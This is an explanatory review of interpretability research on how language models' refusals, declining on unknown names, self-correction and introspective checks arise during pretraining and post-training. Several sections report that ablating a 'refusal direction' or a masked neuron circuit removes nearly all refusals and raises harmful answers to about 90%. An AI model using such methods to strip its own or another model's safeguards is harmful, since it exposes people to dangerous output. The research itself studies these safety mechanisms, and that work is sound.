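# Where language models' internal checks against unwanted outputs come from during training

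## What an internal check is and which training stages could produce it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to continue ordinary text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The assistant sometimes withholds text it would otherwise have written, or corrects text it has already written. For example, it may refuse a request for help with a weapon, reply that it has no record of a person, or interrupt a calculation to fix a mistake.

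An internal check is a learned mechanism that detects an unwanted output, or a situation likely to produce one, and acts to prevent or correct it. Training has several stages, which use different data and objectives. A developer who knows which stage produced a check also knows which changes to the training recipe could weaken it.

An internal check has two parts: recognition, in which the model internally represents that something is wrong, and action, in which that representation changes its output. A model can recognize a problem without acting on it, and much of the disagreement about where checks come from arises because studies measured different parts.

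### Four kinds of check

Researchers have studied the refusal of harmful requests more than any other internal check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone, which a list of forbidden words could not do.

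Another kind of check makes a model decline when it lacks a fact. In the same study, Haiku received the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a dialogue and continued with pickleball. When a user asked it the question as an assistant, it apologised and answered that it had no definitive record of such a person. Declining is the default for any question to the assistant, and internal features that respond to familiar names switch the default off. This can cause errors. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to weaken the default, and the model credits him with a paper by other people.

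Models can also correct their own mistakes, though unevenly. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models fix errors that come from elsewhere but not errors in their own answers. Adding "Wait" after the faulty answer was often enough to trigger a correction, so the models were able to correct themselves but didn't do so unprompted.

The last kind of check is noticing an unintended output or a disturbance in the model's own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this by adding a pattern of numbers that stands for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal state while it is working, then asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that its state does not fit the rest of the conversation. This kind fits the definition least well because the model's only action is a truthful report.

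None of these is an external filter, which is a separate program that reads the request or the answer and blocks it. One example is Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta fine-tuned to detect harmful content. We know where a filter comes from because somebody built it for that purpose.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

Researchers look for a check inside a model by studying its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. They can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space whose strength tracks some concept or behaviour.

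The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fed models true and false statements, such as claims that a city lies in a certain country, and computed

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer. The same vector can serve as a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Theirs takes the activation $h$ for a new statement and calculates $p = \sigma(h^\top d)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A high $p$ means "true".

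A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts shows that information about harm is available to a classifier, but not that the model has learned a concept of harm or uses it. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a probe can score highly on this task even at initialization, before the model has learned anything. This is possible because the two sets of prompts differ in ways that random weights preserve.

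Interventions are a more direct test of whether the model uses a direction. Steering adds the direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal effect on it. In one example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), steering led a chat model to refuse a question about the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

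Steering also has a weakness, because a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model. When Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the unknown-fact check in *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used pushes about twice the size of the activations. They compared the results with pushes along ten random directions, and without that comparison the experiment would be much weaker evidence that the specific direction mattered.

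Researchers can use these tools to separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* extracts a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from chat models. Adding either to a harmless request can produce a refusal, so that test doesn't distinguish them. A second test appends a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model must answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the "No" in place. The refusal direction can therefore change what the model does without changing its assessment of the request. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions in aligned models and proposes a fine-tuning method that links them.

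The same researchers used this split to build a "Latent Guard", which flags requests by reading the model's internal harmfulness signal. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, the Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It is a hybrid of an internal and an external check, because it relies on the model's own recognition of harm but the developer adds the step that acts on it.

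### Discrimination is the test

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. It has no check, because its refusals don't depend on whether a request is harmful. A tester who sent only harmful requests could wrongly conclude that it has a weak one.

The important measure is discrimination, which is the true positive rate (how often the check fires when it should) minus the false positive rate (how often it fires when it should not). The invented model scores zero. A model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones scores 38 points, so it does have a check, though one that misses most harmful requests. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones may look more cautious, but it scores only 5 points.

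A real model can report a detection about as often when there is nothing to detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model before assistant training. At all but the strongest injection setting, the base model reported an injected thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of the trials that had one and in 42.3% of the trials that had none. At a moderate injection strength, the chat version reported one in 10.8% of the trials that had one and in none of the others. Comparing the two models only on trials with an injected thought would wrongly make the base model look better at detecting them.

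Even the subtraction can mislead if the comparison is badly chosen. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) asked a model to answer YES or NO to whether it had detected an injection. At first the model seemed to detect strong injections into early layers well, but the injections turned out to shift its answers towards YES in general. A fair test has to include questions whose correct answer is NO even when an injection is present.

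The same subtraction can be applied inside a model. Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents, single entries in a dictionary of features learned from a model's activations. They scored each latent by how often it is active on names the model cannot recall facts about, minus how often it is active on names it can. They did this separately for basketball players, films, cities and songs, then ranked each latent by its lowest score so that one specialised in films, for example, could not come out on top.

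### What each training stage rewards

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are the best ones for studying the training stages, because the institute publishes the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the current training recipe.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific documents, code and other text. The model is trained to predict each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it, with a penalty of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ that is small when the model gave high probability to the actual token. This objective doesn't reward honesty or caution, and it favors a plausible guess after an unfamiliar name, which is why the model answered pickleball. Recognizing errors could still reduce the penalty, because the text after a wrong step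 in a worked solution is easier to predict if the model represents the step as wrong.

Mid-training keeps that objective but changes the text. Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mix in material that resembles the data used in later stages. This material includes instructions and answers from Tülu 3, an earlier fine-tuning collection, with the special chat-format markers removed, and synthetic reasoning traces written to exercise skills such as self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking. A further stage then teaches the model to handle long documents. The resulting model is called the "base model".

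Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The loss is again next-token prediction, but in the Olmo 2 recipe that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes, it counts only the assistant's tokens. SFT uses far less data than pretraining, around 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion for Olmo 2, according to Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). In Olmo 3's reasoning model, three safety collections supply roughly 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples, or 4%. SFT trains the model to refuse wherever the example answer is a refusal, but it never shows the model a bad answer labelled as bad.

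Preference training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to score well with that network. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second network. Given a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

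Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training on the contrast between two answers can teach a model things that imitation cannot. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, but preference training that paired the same kind of answers with poor ones from a tiny model made it better.

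The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its result is correct and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes each correct answer more likely with weight 0.75 and each wrong answer less likely with weight 0.25. An answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it still gets the full reward of 1, so this stage can strengthen self-correction without rewarding it directly.

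A training stage can change behavior that its rewards don't target. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Yet the 32B reasoning model's safety score rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 when the team ran that stage about three times as long.

### Three accounts of origin

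According to one account, a model learns during pretraining both to recognize an unwanted output and to act on that recognition, and later stages strengthen this check. Error correction is the natural candidate for such a check. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, found that an Olmo 2 model with 7 billion parameters already corrected some of its own wrong reasoning after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

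Another explanation is that recognition comes from pretraining, and post-training connects it to action. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this for refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text and feed into features for harmful requests in general, which respond mostly to dialogue. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning connected the two groups. Ferrando and colleagues reach a similar view of the unknown-fact check.

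The remaining account is that post-training builds the mechanism itself. The best example so far is the detection of injected thoughts, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that base models lack the relevant circuit and traces the ability to preference training.

The accounts make different predictions for tests on base models, for series of checkpoints, and for crosscoders. A crosscoder is a dictionary of latents that researchers train on two models at once to see what the models share.

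| Account | Base model | Crosscoder (base and chat) | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in pretraining, strengthened later | Acts, with discrimination above zero | Shared latents for recognition and action | Discrimination climbs during pretraining and keeps climbing |
| Recognition first, action connected later | Recognises but does not act | Shared latents for recognition; new or rewired ones for action | Recognition appears in pretraining, action in post-training |
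| Built in post-training | Neither recognises nor acts | Latents found only in the chat model | Nothing until one post-training stage, then both parts |

A single result rarely shows which account is correct. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds no effective refusal direction in an Olmo base model and a working one by the end of SFT. That counts against the first account but fits the other two equally well, because the experiment tested only action. Only testing recognition in the base model could separate those two. Different accounts may also hold for different checks. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction barely changes during post-training, while the refusal direction in tuned models is very different from the one in the base model.

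A "base model" may already have been trained on assistant answers. Olmo 3 is trained on Tülu 3 answers before post-training starts, so a check in its base version could come mostly from those answers rather than from ordinary text. Using a checkpoint from before mid-training only partly solves this problem, because even Olmo 2's pretraining text contains transcripts of conversations with assistants, as Šekrst points out. Pythia, an older family of open models, was trained on text from before such transcripts were common, so a check in a Pythia model would be much harder to attribute to imitation of chatbots.

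## Refusal in base models: prompting and intervention

If a base model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, post-training cannot have created that check. Researchers have tested whether base models do this by sending them requests and by intervening on the direction that controls refusal in chat models.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computes the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

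$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation that prompt $t$ produces at layer $l$ and token position $i$. The study uses only the positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, where the model has read the whole request but has written nothing. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector. The researchers chose among the candidates by testing them on 32 further instructions of each kind, looking for one that removed refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

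This worked in all 13 chat models they studied, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, and ablating the direction reduced their refusals. In Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. The ablation did more than block stock phrases, because the same model could still write out a refusal word for word when a user asked it to.

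The direction's meaning is less clear. The researchers say the term "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of requests and argues that refusal involves more than one. If so, a base model could have a refusal mechanism that a single direction misses.

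In an appendix to the 2024 study, the researchers tested whether fine-tuning learns the refusal direction from scratch. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the corresponding base models, then measured how closely the activations aligned with each chat model's refusal direction. The base models' results were nearly the same as the chat models', with high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it.

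This result is evidence only about whether base models recognize dangerous requests. The researchers assumed that base models do not refuse, and in this test they measured activations without changing them. A base model that represented a request as dangerous but still answered it would give the same result.

### Asking a base model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models do refuse. They sent the 100 JailbreakBench requests to the base and chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The chat version of LLaMA 1 was Vicuna, which developers outside Meta had fine-tuned from the base model. The study counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

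On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was therefore 45 percentage points before post-training and 87 after. By this measure, post-training roughly doubled an existing check, as the first of the three accounts predicts.

The exact rates deserve little weight, because a base model only continues text and small changes to the prompt can change the continuation a lot. Kissane and colleagues had to present each request as a turn in a conversation between user and assistant. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed the conversation format. For LLaMA 1, they dropped Vicuna's usual opening sentence, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, so that it couldn't influence the responses.

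Earlier evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions. When the experimenters started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Qi and colleagues explain that text naturally continues without complying after a refusal phrase, a pattern a model should already learn in pretraining.

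Here the experimenters had already decided that the model would refuse, so finishing the refusal isn't a check. But the result shows that to refuse selectively, a base model needs only to begin its answers to harmful requests, and not harmless ones, with the first few words of a refusal.

### Steering and ablating base models

Kissane and colleagues tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. They used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a refusal direction from the base and chat versions of each model. Adding either direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, and made it refuse harmless requests too. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction removed nearly all the refusals that the base model had been making unprompted.

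The ablation is the more informative result because removing only one direction out of a thousand or more eliminated the behaviour. It also shows that the output of these two base models depended on that direction. The appendix had left this in doubt, since the direction might have represented harm without affecting the output. The direction might still represent harm rather than refusal itself, but the models have a working check in either case.

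LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but with short, blunt statements rather than the long moral explanations Vicuna gave. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", a response that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Ablating the direction did not significantly change its refusal rate. In Vicuna, ablating the chat model's direction suppressed refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. For this pair, fine-tuning seems to have added a new refusal mechanism, or at least greatly changed the old one.

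One possible reason is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model. Its answers were often poor, and sometimes it just repeated the instruction. Another is that the method finds the wrong direction for this kind of refusal. Subtracting harmless from harmful activations gives a direction related to harm, and if the model declines because "I don't know how" is a likely continuation, ablating that direction won't stop it. Kissane and colleagues suggest that incompetent refusals may have a separate direction, which researchers would have to extract with different data.

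Incompetence alone would not obviously explain why the model refused harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 cannot have refused more than about 10% of them. However, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and many of the harmful ones may have been harder or stranger. A model that declines unfamiliar tasks would then appear to be detecting harm. Comparing harmful and harmless requests of similar difficulty would show whether the model was responding to harm or to unfamiliarity.

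The third possible reason is the training data. LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models whose web text all predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### The dispute over contamination

Readers of the post questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. Web text from after November 2022 contains ChatGPT transcripts, including refusals, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse by imitating a chat model. The check would then still appear during pretraining, but it would have come from another company's post-training.

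Developers also add such material on purpose. Commenters pointed out that the technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining on text written by earlier Qwen models and on "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen 1.5 was trained the same way, but its base version handled the chat format without trouble, which would be surprising for a model that had seen only ordinary web pages.

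Filtering the pretraining data could also make refusals more likely, without adding any. Google removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's pretraining text. If a filter deletes passages in which someone answers a harmful request and keeps those in which someone declines, declining becomes the more likely continuation. One commenter guessed that filtering mattered more for Gemma than ChatGPT transcripts did.

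LLaMA 1 is the main evidence against the filtering explanation. Most of its training text is web pages, and the rest comes from sources such as books and code, which are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. The commenter who had proposed the explanation withdrew it because of this result, but still thought that filtered and synthetic data probably explain why recent base models refuse so fluently.

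One of the post's authors then tested Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public, searchable collection of text. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the conversation began with Vicuna's opening sentence, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. A commenter searched the Pile for refusals of this kind and found none, so Pythia probably did not copy them from its training text.

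*Base LLMs refuse too* treats Pythia as another base model that refuses, but these numbers are weak evidence for a check because they come without a refusal rate for harmless requests. A model that refuses every harmful request after a particular opening sentence may well refuse everything after that sentence, in which case it isn't distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The 13% figure has the same problem, especially since Pythia often wrote nonsense.

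A base model could learn to refuse from ordinary text because it predicts what the speaker in its prompt would say next. Commenters noted that an assistant who receives a harmful instruction will often decline, and one added that the model would probably predict a "henchman" to be less scrupulous. Many people on forums also say that they can't help or don't know how. If this explanation is right, refusal in a base model depends heavily on the role that the prompt sets up, so it is unreliable.

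The claim that refusal comes from pretraining can mean that it arises during that stage or that models learn it from ordinary human writing. The first claim holds for Qwen and Gemma, since both refused selectively before post-training began, whatever their training text contained. The second rests on LLaMA 1 and Pythia, whose refusals were of a different kind. Of these two models, only LLaMA 1 was tested by ablating the refusal direction, which had little effect. A developer who removed all AI-written text from a pretraining corpus therefore could not count on the model developing a check like Gemma's.

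Developers can also add safety data to pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), this cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92% before any fine-tuning.

### Searching for a refusal circuit

A direction shows that something in the model controls refusal, but not which parts of the network produce it. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for a refusal circuit, which they define as a small set of components that can produce refusals by itself. They searched among the neurons of the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, and left the attention layers, which move information between tokens, intact.

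Their method learns a mask, which is a list of switches that keep or silence each neuron. The model's weights stay frozen and training adjusts only the switches. The data were 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and with a compliant answer. With only the neurons that mask $M$ keeps, the model should give the refusal a high probability, so the first part of the loss is

$$-\log p_{M}(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_{\text{harmful}})$$

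The second part rewards the model for writing the compliant answer when the kept neurons are silenced. A third part penalises the number of neurons kept.

The intact models refused 48% (Llama 3 8B), 35% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 16% (Mistral 7B) of harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The masks kept less than 1% of the parameters. Each model refused every request with only those neurons switched on, and none with only those neurons switched off. According to an appendix, the test used only 50 prompts.

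A larger test used 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and compared the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Refusal rate on HarmBench | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% |

Ablating the circuit also raised the rate of harmful answers in every model, from 33–48% to about 90%. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak refusal circuits and that these circuits cause the models' refusals.

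Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. The Mistral model in the ablation test is the instruction-tuned version, so its result is not evidence about pretraining. In Qwen, silencing random neurons removed well over half of the refusals, which suggests that the behaviour is easy to break in general. The test also used only one random selection of neurons per model. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both came out long after ChatGPT, so the dispute about contamination applies to them too.

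### Finding a circuit or creating one

The bigger worry is that choosing a mask, meaning which parts of a network to keep, is a form of training and can produce abilities that the network did not have. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) demonstrated this with image classifiers. Without changing any weights, the researchers found that a subnetwork of a large, randomly weighted network performed as well as a smaller network trained in the normal way.

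A mask can supply most of an easy skill but much less of a hard one. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) learned masks for the language model BERT and for copies of it whose main layers they had reset to random values. On labelling parts of speech, the masks reached 93.4% accuracy with the trained model and 87.5% with the reset copies. On working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the figures were 86.9% and 54.3%. *Break It Down* (2023) runs a similar control on its own masks, and warns that if a random network gave equal results, the subnetwork could not be tied to anything the model had learned.

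Refusal is probably easy to supply in this way, because a mask only has to make the opening words of a refusal likely. Qi and colleagues showed that a base model will complete a refusal once it has those words. The random neurons in *SafeEvo* don't test for this, because they weren't optimised for anything. A better control would be to train a mask to produce an arbitrary reply that the base model never gives, such as a remark about the weather in response to every harmful request. If that worked equally well, we could infer little from the refusal result about what the model had learned.

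The 100% refusal rate is a reason for suspicion. *SafeSeek* (2026), an earlier system with the same basic approach, trains its mask to preserve the full model's own predictions. Applied to a base model that refuses half of all harmful requests, such a mask should give a circuit that also refuses about half. The *SafeEvo* mask is instead trained to produce refusals that the experimenters supplied, and the resulting circuit refuses far more often than the full model. The rest of the network may normally suppress the circuit, so that isolating it reveals its full strength. The ablation results don't clearly support this explanation, because the mask was also trained to make the rest of the network comply.

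Some evidence suggests that the search finds something real. Independent searches on the same model found circuits that shared 26% of their neurons, whereas two random selections of that size would share less than 1%. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned only the neurons in the circuit. Averaged over four runs, Llama 3 then gave harmful answers to 5.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 20.3% when they fine-tuned the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons have unusual influence over refusal, but so would neurons that help produce "I cannot" in any context, even if they weren't part of a check.

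The 26% figure also makes it hard to interpret how the circuit changes during post-training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on refusals and searched for a circuit at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous mask. They measured the overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ as $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints, and the base model's circuit overlapped by only about 60% with the one found several checkpoints later. They describe this as gradual drift and suggest it could explain why safety training sometimes damages other abilities.

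The mask could also have drifted because many masks are equally good solutions and the search found different ones at different checkpoints. Each search starts from the previous mask, which keeps the circuits at neighbouring checkpoints similar and partly explains the high overlaps. To find out how much of the drift comes from the model, one would repeat the search the same number of times on a single unchanged checkpoint, again starting from the previous mask.

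### Whether the circuit refuses harmless requests

The mask was trained only on harmful requests, with a refusal as the target every time, so the loss never rewarded the circuit for answering a harmless question. A circuit that refused every prompt would have scored the same 100%, with a discrimination of zero. Yu and colleagues did not test the isolated circuit on harmless requests, so their result shows that a small set of neurons is enough to produce refusals, but not that those neurons can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

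The same paper's results for intact models are better evidence of a check in base models. The XSTest benchmark has 250 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 harmful ones in similar wording. The intact Llama 3 8B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 64.5% of the harmful ones, so it refused at most about 35% of the harmful ones. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is therefore at most 35 points, compared with roughly 55 if we use HarmBench for the harmful requests instead. Similar wording makes the test harder, and part of what looks like recognition of harm in a base model may be a response to alarming words.

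## Base-model features that tuned models use for a new purpose

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, and many of the base model's features survive it. A check in the tuned model could therefore depend on a feature that pretraining produced for another purpose. Researchers test this by finding a feature's direction in the base model and intervening on it in the tuned model.

### The transfer design

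The researcher computes a direction from the base model's activations and steers the tuned model with it at the same layer. The result is hard to interpret without three comparisons. Steering the base model with the same direction shows whether the direction already produced the behaviour before post-training. Steering the tuned model with a direction computed from its own activations shows how large an effect to expect. Random vectors of the same size again serve as a control.

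The method only works if the two models represent things in roughly the same way. Du and colleagues tested this for factual knowledge. While a model judged a false statement, they replaced some of its activations with activations from a true statement. Activations from the base model almost always moved the tuned model's answer towards "TRUE", but activations from the tuned model often failed to do the same in the base model. Tuned models can apparently still use the base model's representations, but also have newer ones that the base model can't use.

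Suppose that adding a base-model direction to the activations makes the tuned model refuse but not the base model. The direction then existed before post-training, but at least part of the route from it to a refusal developed later. This doesn't show when the whole mechanism developed, because the direction may be only one of several inputs to it. The added direction may also be much stronger than it ever is in normal use, in which case it can trigger the check without being the usual trigger.

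The result is harder to interpret when a direction from the base model fails to transfer to the tuned model. Post-training may have replaced the direction, or the researchers may have extracted the wrong one.

### Known and unknown names

The best evidence that tuned models reuse base-model features is for the unknown-fact check. Ferrando and colleagues used existing dictionaries of latents trained on the Gemma 2 base models' activations on pretraining text. They prompted the base models to complete facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

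The best latents respond to very small changes in a name. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan", and the same pair separates *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent was active on 53% of song titles released after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the known-name latent on 6%. The latents' correlation with word probability was negligible, which suggests that they don't simply track how predictable each word is.

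Ferrando and colleagues then intervened on these latents in the chat models. Strengthening the unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Editing the weights so that no layer could write along the latent's direction made it refuse far fewer. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly on average, though in one example the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, instead of refusing. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, strengthening the known-name latent did not reduce refusals.

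These latents had a use before the model learned to decline. When Gemma completes a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. Two of these later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the heads attend less to names, even famous ones. The latents therefore seem to help regulate the recall of facts. This is useful for predicting text, which would explain why pretraining produces them.

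Declining to answer more obviously comes from fine-tuning. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals. This fits well with the second account, in which recognition comes from pretraining and post-training teaches the model to act on it.

### Does the chat model normally use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the latents very strongly, so their results don't show what the latents do at ordinary strength. Che and Li (2026) tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They first confirmed that the original steering raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown names, from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-name latent to a high value within its natural range, only at the last token of the name. The refusal rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is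 indistinguishable from zero. At the much higher value that the original steering reaches, it rose by 12 points.

In another test, they matched 148 questions about known names with questions about unknown ones. The model declined 28 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. They copied the latent's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner and calculated how much of that gap the copy reproduced:

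$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in declining after the copy}}{\text{natural gap in declining}}$$

The result was 0.12 for the unknown-name latent and 0.05 for the known-name latent. Copying values in the opposite direction removed 0.07 and 0.20 of the gap. None of the four effects was distinguishable from zero.

These results weaken the claim that the chat model relies on these two latents, but it may still rely on a base-model representation of familiarity, since a dictionary can split one concept among many latents. Che and Li therefore computed a single direction from the difference between known and unknown names. In Llama, installing the direction's natural value reproduced 0.89 of the gap, but removing the direction eliminated only 0.07. In Gemma, installing it reproduced 0.27 of the gap and removing it eliminated 0.61. Information about familiarity therefore affects whether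 these models decline, although Llama may have other components that compensate when this direction is missing. Che and Li computed the directions in the chat models, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

Removing the latents had small effects, which is also compatible with the large effect of Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit, because the edit blocked the direction in every layer and at every token, whereas Che and Li intervened at one place. When Che and Li ran both kinds of test on a refusal direction, intervening at one place lowered refusals by about 6 points, and ablating the direction everywhere lowered them by 45.

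Two other audits that Che and Li cite complicate the original interpretation. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting an invented name and steering a refusal can involve different directions. In a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering a single feature didn't improve calibration, while ablating several together increased hallucination, as one would expect if the check depends on a group of features.

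Models also differ in whether they refuse at all. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and found that refusals rose as recognition of the names fell. But some models never refused and instead produced a confident biography every time. Those models might represent a name as unfamiliar and answer anyway, or they might not represent the unfamiliarity at all. Their answers alone can't show which.

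### Backtracking in reasoning models

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines backtracking as abandoning the current approach to a problem and trying another. The study found that backtracking takes up a larger share of the output in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Backtracking is related to error correction, but a model can also backtrack from a correct answer.

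*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its much larger model R1. Ward and colleagues collected 300 pieces of reasoning from the tuned model and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. They ran the same texts through both models and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they then computed a direction by taking the mean of these activations and subtracting the mean over all sentences.

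The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (identical directions score 1). Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the base model.

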